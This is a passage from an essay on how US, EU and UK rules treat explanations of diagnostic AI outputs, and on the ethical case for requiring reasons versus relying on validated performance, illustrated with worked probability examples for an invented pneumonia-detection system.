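Performance tests can expose a shortcut, but only if they include cases from hospitals that did not supply the training data. A reviewer who saw only the results of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network on X-rays from its two training hospitals would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

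In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the draft expects developers to be open about the model's architecture, validate it across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device after sale for problems such as drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. These expectations concern documentation and performance.

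The document is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Until FDA finishes it, companies can treat the draft as a sign of what reviewers want but not as settled policy.

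The FDA's final guidance on model updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a company describes future changes to its model and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The model a doctor uses may therefore differ from the one the FDA originally reviewed.

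### Generative AI and health-record software

Products built on language models are the most likely to write out their reasons in prose, but few have gone through the American regulatory system. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

In August, FDA (2026) invited comments on a discussion paper about such devices. The paper covers how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that it contains 26 questions, including some about agentic AI, and that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Taylor reports that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027.

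One idea in the paper is to evaluate these devices by their competency. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the agency as saying that the approach is broadly inspired by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Such an evaluation would mainly produce evidence of performance. Examiners also ask medical students to justify their answers, and FDA could ask the same of a language model. A good justification would be evidence that the model can produce sound medical arguments, but it would not establish what produced its answer.

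A separate federal rule covers the software hospitals use to keep records. Since January 2025, developers with federal certification have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in outside validation. A doctor could learn from them that a sepsis score had never been tested outside the hospital that built it, but not why a particular patient scored highly. In December 2025 the health department's technology office, which runs the certification programme, proposed removing this requirement as part of wider deregulation.

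### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates diagnostic software as a medical device first. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. A parallel regulation covers laboratory tests.

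The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI product is high-risk if one of the product laws listed in Annex I covers it and a third party has to assess it. The list includes both medical device regulations, and most diagnostic AI is high-risk under this rule. A system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A few of these uses are in healthcare.

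Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Articles 13 and 14 come closest to asking for an explanation.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" could mean knowing what a score of 0.91 indicates, for example that 70 of every 100 patients with such a score turn out to have pneumonia, which is evidence of performance. Or it could mean knowing why a particular patient scored 0.91, which would take a substantive explanation.

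The article's details support the less demanding reading. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so the article seems to permit high-risk systems that have no such ability. The instructions must also cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance for specific groups where appropriate, and how to collect and interpret the logs.

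Article 14 requires human oversight. The system must be provided to the hospital in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools, if available, as something to take into account. A hospital could meet much of this requirement by training its staff, and the article does not say how to check whether an interpretation tool is faithful.

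Neither article applies to diagnostic devices yet. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices.

The European Commission could also limit the requirements before they apply to devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new paragraph in Article 2 that allows this. The Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where product law already provides equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which systems and requirements are affected. The paragraph applies to Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices.

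A pending Commission proposal from December 2025 goes further and would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I as part of a revision of device law. In the marked-up text, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to Section B products, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. Their requirements would then apply to diagnostic software only if lawmakers or the Commission wrote them into the device rules.

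The device industry supports that outcome. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by its trade association, argues that the device regulations are already rigorous and that a second set of requirements adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new technology. The association failed to get medical devices exempted in the political agreement of 7 May 2026, and now seeks the same result through the revision of device law. Its argument is strongest for clinical evidence, which device law already requires in detail, and weaker for explanations, because the current device regulations do not mention AI.

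### Emergency triage and the right to an explanation

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, individuals have a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording, but patients are unlikely to benefit much from the right before the Annex III requirements begin in December 2027.

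Most diagnostic devices fall outside Article 86 because they are high-risk through Annex I and do not appear in Annex III. The right would not normally cover software that reads screening mammograms, grades biopsies or suggests rare diseases. The main exception is point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers systems that classify emergency calls, systems that set priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It therefore includes software that sorts people arriving at an emergency department by urgency. It also includes software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, since that software classifies the calls.

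Some products are harder to classify. For example, a program might look for bleeding in the brain on emergency scans and move suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. It sorts scans rather than patients, but it still affects who gets treated first. The Act does not define a triage system, so a court might count the program as one. The pneumonia system would raise the same question if the hospital used its flags to decide which emergency department patients a doctor should see first.

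Annex III also covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance. These systems may use a patient's diagnosis, but they do not usually diagnose patients.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is narrower than its title suggests. The hospital must explain the AI system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. If a man with chest pain waits four hours because triage software rated him as low priority, the hospital could tell him that the software suggested the rating and that a nurse agreed because his pulse, blood pressure and first ECG were normal. This explanation may well satisfy Article 86, even if nobody knows why the software rated him as it did.

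If the Commission's proposal for device law is adopted, it will be less clear which rules apply to triage software. Much of this software is also a medical device, so it would fall under both Section B of Annex I, where few articles apply, and Annex III, where Article 86 applies. Article 2 does not make it obvious which classification would prevail.

### Meaningful information about an automated decision

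European data-protection law requires more. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's credit inadequate.

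The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using CK's personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

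This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a substantive explanation. A complete and accurate log would fail the court's test, and so would a plausible account of principles the system did not apply. The suggested solution also answers one of Woodward's what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

Such an explanation is easy to produce for a small risk score. The company could recalculate the score with a temperature of 37.0 °C instead of 38.4 °C and tell the patient whether the result would have changed. Producing one for an X-ray is much harder, because an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. The company would have to edit the image, for example by removing the haze from the right lung, and make sure that the edit had not introduced another signal that the model responded to.

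The court ruled that the company cannot refuse disclosure just to keep its methods secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which will weigh the company's interests against the individual's rights and decide how much to disclose.

The ruling will apply to few diagnoses, however, because the right to this information depends on a decision "based solely on automated processing". If a doctor considers the system's output and then decides, the decision is not solely automated. The right would more likely apply to an app that turned patients away from a clinic without human review.

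An AI score may count as an automated decision even when a doctor is involved. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders drew strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same applies to a pneumonia score if the doctors at a hospital almost always follow it. The patient would have to show that the comparison holds even though doctors, unlike lenders, have a professional duty to examine patients and can order further tests.

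### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, require manufacturers to show that their devices are safe and perform as intended. Amendments in force since June 2025 also set stricter requirements for monitoring devices after sale. The regulations do not require manufacturers to provide explanations of their diagnostic software's outputs.

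BS/AAMI 34971, published in Britain in 2023, gives more specific advice. It is a guide to applying ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices, to machine learning. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies ways a device could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

This method treats a model's opacity as one possible source of harm to manage among others. With the pneumonia system, one hazard is that a doctor cannot tell when a high score comes from the portable scanner rather than the lungs. The manufacturer might reduce that risk by testing the model on portable films from other hospitals, retraining it, or warning users about such films. It might also add an explanation of each score. But the guide draws attention to overtrust, and a convincing heat map could worsen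 it. A manufacturer following this method would therefore have to test the explanation as a part of the device that can fail.

In England, both manufacturers and the organisations that use their products, such as hospitals, must keep a log of hazards and a written case that health software is safe. The NHS standard DCB0129 sets this requirement for manufacturers, and DCB0160 sets it for the organisations using the software. These documents record people's assessment of the system and do not explain how it assessed a particular patient.

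British data-protection law resembles the GDPR. When a significant decision about someone is made without meaningful human involvement, that person is entitled to information about it, and can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. British courts may take C-203/22 into account but do not have to follow it, because the ruling came after Britain left the EU.

The British government is considering changes to the rules for medical AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), set up to advise it, published its recommendations on 10 September. Its remit covers device safety, transparency, accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern their use of AI. The commission drew on a public call for evidence, discussions with members of the public, and specialist working groups.

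Its recommendations are advice to the government and the MHRA and do not themselves create requirements. A cross-government response is due separately. In October, MHRA and FDA officials discussed regulatory frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

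## The case for requiring reasons

Regulators mostly let companies sell diagnostic systems without explaining the systems' individual diagnoses. Many ethicists, lawyers and doctors think clinicians should not use such systems, however well they perform. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 papers that argued for or against requiring explanations. The papers disagreed, and opinion did not shift toward either side over the six years they spanned. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, also found no clear agreement.

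Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the decision. They would rule out opaque systems that decide alone, and they complain that many papers argue as if every opaque system decided alone. The complaint is fair, but four of the arguments for requiring explanations also apply to systems that a clinician consults.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

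According to Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, explanations allow a doctor and a system to resolve a disagreement, whichever of them is wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a doctor and a system give different diagnoses, the doctor should believe the one with better support.
2. To compare the support, she has to know what each diagnosis rests on.
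3. If the system gives no reasons, she knows only what her own diagnosis rests on.
4. She therefore has no rational way to decide which to believe.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, gave an early version of the argument for requiring reasons. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, develop it with a distinction from epistemology. First-order evidence bears directly on a question, as a swollen calf does on whether a patient has a blood clot. Higher-order evidence is a sign that someone else has evidence, such as a colleague's word that it is a clot. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask him what he saw, but an opaque system gives her only an answer and a success rate.

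Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 85%. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the two make different mistakes, so she shouldn't always defer to the system. She also knows when she is likely to be wrong, for example because she is tired or the case is unusual, but she can't tell which cases are hard for the system. Herrmann and colleagues cite an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% probability.

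An overall success rate can also hide how often a system misses a particular condition. The system could be right in 950 of 1,000 cases and still miss 30 of the 40 blood clots among them.

In an invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department ten days after a knee replacement, short of breath and with a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her temperature is 37.9 °C, one calf is swollen, and her chest film shows a small haze at the base of the right lung. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The AI system ranks pneumonia first. The haze fits both diagnoses, because a clot can damage the lung tissue it cuts off from blood. But pneumonia usually needs antibiotics, while an embolism needs blood thinners, which are risky so soon after an operation.

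To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these are the only two possibilities and the doctor thinks an embolism is twice as likely as pneumonia, which makes its probability 67%. Suppose also that, in a validation study, the system ranked pneumonia first for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients with an embolism. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio of those figures:

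odds of embolism = 2 × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.5

This is a probability of 33%, so the system's bare answer should make her think pneumonia more likely. Herrmann and colleagues call such disagreements rationally irresolvable, which is too strong. However, the calculation assumes that the two figures hold for patients like this one and that the system's answer adds to what the doctor already knows. Further disclosures could undermine either assumption. Each row of the table after the second assumes that she also knows the system's answer and the two figures.

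| What the doctor learns | Kind of disclosure | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | None | 67% |
| The system ranks pneumonia first; the two figures | Evidence of performance | 33% |
| The system never received the letter about the operation | Recorded step | About 60% |
| The ranking came from the haze, which she had already considered | Substantive explanation | About 67% |
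| The ranking came from the use of a portable scanner | Substantive explanation | About 67% |
| "The haze favours pneumonia" | Stated reason | 33% |

The missing letter matters because a system that doesn't know about a recent operation will probably miss more embolisms. If it ranked pneumonia first for 60% of patients with an embolism, instead of 20%, the odds of an embolism would be 2 × (0.60 / 0.80) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The hospital may never have measured that figure, in which case the doctor would have to guess it, but she would at least know from the log that she needs to.

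No log would contain the information in the next two rows. If the ranking came from the haze, the doctor already used that evidence to reach her 67% and should not count it again, although the software's answer still adds something if it reads haze better than she does. If the ranking came from the portable scanner, and doctors use portable scanners equally often for both diseases, the answer is no evidence of which disease the patient has.

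The stated reason in the last row sounds like the explanation two rows above it, but it should not change her estimate of 33% unless someone has tested whether the system's stated reasons match what drives its answers.

A doctor might object that she should just order a CT scan of the lung arteries, since an untreated embolism can kill and she would want the scan at 33% as well as at 67%. That is a good answer for this patient, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that new evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement. But the doctor may have to decide about blood thinners before the scan, some patients can't safely have the contrast dye, and many diseases have no decisive test.

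Herrmann and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about explanations, the remedy their own side proposes. If a heat map marks tissue far from the suspected tumour, the doctor can't tell whether the mark is a bizarre error or a sign of disease that medicine has not yet recognised. Even a faithful explanation may therefore leave her unsure what to believe.

### Answering for the diagnosis

The second argument is about responsibility:

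1. The doctor answers for the diagnosis, whether or not software contributed to it.
2. People should have to answer for a judgement only if they had the means to assess what they relied on.
3. A doctor who relies on a diagnosis without reasons lacks those means.
4. Either she should not rely on it, or she should not have to answer for it.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides of the debate. Its writers, who include intensive-care doctors, warn that worries about accountability can add to "decision paralysis" in intensive care, where doctors have little time. In a survey they cite, 71% of intensive-care staff doubted that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure, though opacity may be only one reason. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors will follow the machine to avoid blame.

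A record of steps would help the doctor defend her conduct, for example by showing that she opened the sources the system cited. Some legal scholars whom Blackman and Veerapen quote think a court would mainly ask whether she acted with reasonable skill and care. She might win such a case without anyone knowing why the system ranked pneumonia first. But she would need medical reasons to defend the diagnosis itself.

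Those reasons can be her own, which is the main difficulty for premise 3. Blackman and Veerapen see AI as one source among many and compare it to clinical guidelines. They note that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, yet doctors use them and are still responsible for their decisions. Critics of the argument also point out that human judgement is opaque, although *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes that it is as opaque as AI.

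The comparison with guidelines is weaker than it looks, because even a guideline based on opinion normally states which patients it covers and which findings matter, so a doctor can check whether it fits her patient. If she agrees with the system, she can cite the findings that convinced her, but her own reasons will not always be enough. If she would have treated the woman for an embolism and switched to pneumonia only because of the system's answer, she can cite only its track record. This will happen in some of the cases where the system is most useful, because a system that never changed a doctor's mind would not improve her diagnoses much.

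Herrmann and colleagues suggest moving some of the responsibility to manufacturers and health systems. They mention software under development that recommends stitching patterns during heart-valve repair. A surgeon has little time to weigh the software's reasons during an operation, so requiring an explanation would not make her much better able to answer for the result.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) proposes leaving the decision with the doctor and changing what the AI does. On this view, people need to be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do without explaining the AI. One of Buijsman's examples is a system for suspected sepsis that proposes hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician then bases the diagnosis on test results she understands. Similarly,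 software could suggest a CT scan for the woman with the swollen calf, and the doctor could use the scan to defend the diagnosis.

This is a good compromise, but it leaves some decisions unexplained. In another of Buijsman's examples, a Swedish breast-screening procedure, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a flag from either leads to further tests. If only the software flags a woman's mammogram, she will eventually get a diagnosis that a doctor can explain, but she may not get a reason for being called back.

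### Consent and contesting a diagnosis

Patients have their own claim to reasons:

1. Patients are entitled to refuse treatment and to challenge the diagnosis behind it.
2. To do either in an informed way, they need to learn what the diagnosis rests on.
3. If nobody knows what it rests on, nobody can tell them.
4. Clinicians should therefore not give patients diagnoses that nobody can explain.

The argument for requiring reasons is weaker for consent than for challenges to a diagnosis. Patients who know the risks and alternatives can consent to drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. The patient asks why, and the radiologist has only the score and a heat map.

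Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation for patients could cover the system's recommendation, its confidence and what that means in practice, its known limitations, and the alternatives. It would succeed if patients could answer questions about these points afterwards. A radiologist could provide all of this without knowing why the score was 87% rather than 40%. Most of it is evidence of performance in plain language, which neither a log nor a substantive explanation could replace.

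Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI to diagnoses of idiopathic disease, where doctors don't know the cause, and to diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the other possibilities. Patients consent to treatment in both situations. But a doctor who doesn't know what caused a disease can still explain how she recognised it, and one who reached a diagnosis by exclusion can list the diseases she ruled out and the tests she used. In both cases the patient can learn why the doctor chose this diagnosis over others, which the patient can't learn from an opaque system.

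Patients who want to challenge a diagnosis may also need to know why the model ruled out other diagnoses. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, distinguish patients who want to know how certain a diagnosis is, patients who are surprised by it, and patients who suspect that something went wrong. A surprised patient might say that her neighbour has the same symptoms but a different diagnosis, and ask why she has this disease and not the other one. Ploug and Holm argue that current methods mostly list the features a model uses to classify patients, and often don't explain why it ruled out the alternatives.

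In an earlier paper on contestable AI diagnosis (2020), Ploug and Holm said patients should be able to contest the data, bias, the system's performance, and its role in the decision. An accurate record provides much of what patients need to contest the data and the system's role. If the woman with the swollen calf learned that the system had never received the letter about her operation, she could object at once. To contest bias or performance, she would need test results for patients like her. None of these challenges necessarily requires a substantive explanation of her diagnosis.

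Buijsman argues that patients need to know the system's reasons to make one kind of objection, in which they accept all the facts but reject the reasoning. For example, a patient might agree that her film shows a haze and that she has a slight fever, but think that the system gave these findings too much weight compared with her swollen calf. She can't make that objection unless someone can tell her how much weight the system gave each finding.

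A second opinion could make reasons unnecessary, because a doctor who examines the patient afresh can correct the diagnosis without finding out what was wrong with the first one. Ploug and Holm agree that patients may sometimes need a right to a second opinion to contest a diagnosis effectively. They add that explanations of a model's inner workings will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting its output.

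Supporters of requiring reasons reply that patients need some grounds to ask for a second opinion. Ploug and Holm expect many patients, perhaps most, to accept what the professional tells them. Seeing a bad reason for a diagnosis could prompt some of them, or their doctors, to check it again. A second opinion also helps only the patient who gets it. If the system gives too little weight to swollen calves, it will do the same with the next patient unless someone finds the cause.

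### What public bodies owe

The fourth argument concerns public hospitals and health ministries:

1. A public body that makes decisions about people's vital interests owes them a justification they could reasonably accept.
2. A public hospital makes such decisions when it uses a system's diagnoses to choose who gets a scan or a bed first.
3. If nobody can say why the system gave a patient her diagnosis, the hospital can't justify her place in the queue.
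4. Public hospitals should therefore not use such a system for this purpose.

Premise 1 draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, that citizens with different beliefs should be able to accept the grounds for the power exercised over them. *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* (Binns, 2018) applies this idea to automated decisions. In medicine, this idea matters most when resources are scarce. *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) argues that accuracy concerns outcomes, while a fair procedure also requires public rationales and a way to get decisions revised.

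Suppose the hospital has one CT scanner at night and uses the system's rankings to order the queue. Because the system ranked pneumonia first, the woman with the swollen calf has to wait until morning. Critics whom Blackman and Veerapen quote would say that justice in healthcare has required good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, but never full transparency about how medical tools work. The hospital could publish a study showing that doctors find embolisms sooner with this queue than with first come, first served. It could let patients appeal to a doctor, and keep a log showing that it treated this woman like everyone else.

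That would be a good justification for the policy. Buijsman replies that this kind of transparency lets people challenge the system as a whole but gives them little help with individual decisions. The woman could accept the policy and still object that it went wrong in her case. If her ranking was due to the portable scanner, neither the study nor the log would show it. Appealing to a doctor might still get her the scan, probably faster than an investigation of the model would.

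Even a substantive explanation would not by itself justify a decision. *Justifiability and AI* draws on a distinction between motivating reasons, which are a person's actual reasons for acting, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. "The portable scanner raised your pneumonia score" could faithfully explain the woman's place in the queue, but it is no reason to make her wait. The hospital would need to know what produced the ranking and show that this was a good basis for deciding who goes first. This is easier with a short published points score, because patients and doctors can argue about each item on it.

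## The case for relying on proven performance

A queue based on a published points score may be easy to debate without helping clinicians find embolisms any sooner. Only a test can show whether it helps. Some doctors, lawyers and philosophers conclude that test results should count most, and that clinicians can have good grounds to trust a diagnosis that nobody can explain.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

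The philosopher Alex London gave an influential defence of relying on proven performance in 2019. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues quote his remark that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes "is in its infancy". Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Pierce and colleagues add that an early trial showed citrus fruit prevented scurvy, which probably saved thousands of sailors long before anyone knew how the fruit worked.

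London also argues that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

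London therefore wants regulators to treat diagnostic AI much like a drug. They would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, require tests on data from varied settings, and compare the system with ordinary care in prospective trials.

The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. The comparison also has the same weakness as comparing opaque AI to idiopathic disease, because a doctor who can't say how lithium works can usually say why she prescribed it to this patient.

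The history of medicine also supports more testing than regulators now require. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) notes that the FDA usually requires no clinical trial for AI devices that reach the market as equivalent to an older device. Doctors' trust in aspirin rests on its clinical trials, so it doesn't justify similar trust in devices that haven't had any.

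### What test results tell a clinician

Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly leaves 95 of every 100 patients without the disease unflagged. What a flag means then depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

share of flagged patients with the disease = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

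For 10,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 900 |
| False alarms | 490 | 450 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 27% | 67% |
| Missed patients | 20 | 100 |
| Unflagged patients who have the disease | 0.2% | 1.2% |

At a prevalence of 2%, nearly three flags in four are false alarms, so a flag justifies another test but probably not a risky treatment. At 10%, two flagged patients in three have the disease. A doctor couldn't learn these rates from an explanation of one patient's flag, even a completely faithful one.

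A clinician can use Bayes' rule to update her own estimate of the chance that a patient has the disease. If the AI flags 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which would raise an estimate of 30% to about 89%.

By the same arithmetic, a hospital that switched to a system that provides explanations but has a sensitivity of 85% would miss 30 patients instead of 20 at the lower prevalence. Whether hospitals really have to choose between accuracy and explanations is disputed.

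These figures are clear only if the definition of the disease is clear. A review cited by Pierce and colleagues found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Most of the models were described as following the same international standard, but most versions of it left out urine output, the standard's most powerful predictor of how patients will fare. A doctor who reads "90% sensitivity" on such a model's label can't tell which definition of kidney injury the figure is based on. Relying on performance therefore requires developers to disclose what they counted as a case.

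### Doubts about explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent, more trustworthy or less biased. They recommend thorough validation, including on outside data, as a more direct way to reach those goals. Their objection is to the methods available in 2021, so better methods could in principle overcome it.

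Babic and colleagues object to how most post hoc explanations work. Developers typically train a second, simpler model to imitate the original, then present the simpler model's workings as the reasons for the original's answer. The imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, developers could just use the simpler model. Its workings may therefore not be the real reasons for the original's answer, and doctors who read them gain what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding," a false sense that they understand the system better.

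An explanation that only approximates the model may be wrong about the very case under investigation. This undermines the common argument that explanations let investigators retrace a mistake and find out who was responsible. The problem is worse when a system has several parts. For the invented pneumonia system, an investigator would have to piece together separate approximations of the image classifier, the extraction model and the language model. Evidence of performance can be a better basis for holding a company to account. If a manufacturer advertised a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital measures 70%, the hospital can complain without knowing why the system fell short.

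Babic and colleagues exempt inherently interpretable models from their criticism and would require them in some cases. Their example is a system that uses predicted kidney damage to decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would accept some loss of accuracy there so that everyone could see the rules in advance. Their reasoning would also cover a queue for a hospital's only CT scanner.

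Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system returns. For example, a doctor could remove the fever from a patient's record and check whether the system still ranked pneumonia first. They offer this as an alternative to explanations, but it would provide part of a substantive explanation, since it shows how the answer changes with the case. Their objection is really to using a second model to explain the first.

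### Trust in a reliable process

Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they don't know how their eyes work. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI and call it computational reliabilism. They argue that if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff have good reason to believe that a given dose is right.

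They take their definition from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. In simplified notation, it is:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

A reliable system and a lucky one can have identical records over ten cases, so a doctor needs evidence about the process as well as a run of right answers. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

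- Verification and validation. Developers compare the software's calculations with known solutions, and its outputs with real data.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- The judgement of experts.

None of these requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning. Like participants in the AI Airlock workshop, Durán and Jongsma object that the methods behind explanations need explaining too. But their own reliabilist theory suggests that if researchers tested an explanation method against a model's behaviour and found that it was usually right, there would be good reason to believe its explanations.

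Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary for reliability, which seems to contradict their main claim. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their approach doesn't require opening the algorithm. They add that their list of indicators is open to additions and has no fixed order of importance. This makes the theory flexible, but it gives a doctor little help when a system did well in validation and badly at the last two hospitals that used it.

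In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning across the sciences. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a further indicator, complementarity, which is present when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

Durán and Jongsma think doctors must still decide what to do with a reliable prediction. If a system reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, though both put safety first. Véliz and colleagues reply that an opaque system can hide such choices. For example, a system might recommend chemotherapy on the assumption that the patient would accept severe pain for a few more months of life. For a diagnosis, test results reveal at least one of these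 choices, which is how many false alarms to accept in order to find more patients. The makers of the system in the table above accepted 490 false alarms to find 180 patients.

### Averages and exceptions

A sensitivity of 90% is an average over a group, so it may not apply to the patient a doctor is treating. Suppose a study includes 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom have had part of a lung removed. The system flags 50 of those 100 patients and 850 of the other 900. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses half the patients who have had part of a lung removed.

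People who favor relying on proven performance reply that all medical evidence comes from groups of patients, and that a drug trial doesn't show whether the drug will help the next patient either. But doctors who know how a drug works can sometimes predict the exceptions. If the kidneys clear the drug, a patient with kidney failure may need a lower dose, even if the trial excluded such patients. Doctors can't reason this way about a model whose workings nobody understands.

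Developers could instead publish results for each subgroup, which would reveal the problem with lung surgery, but small groups give imprecise results. If the study had included only 20 such patients and the system had flagged ten, its true sensitivity for them could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Every patient also belongs to many groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, but only 200 of the 10,000 patients in the example with 2% prevalence have the disease. Developers therefore have to choose which groups to examine, and they may not think of the one that matters.

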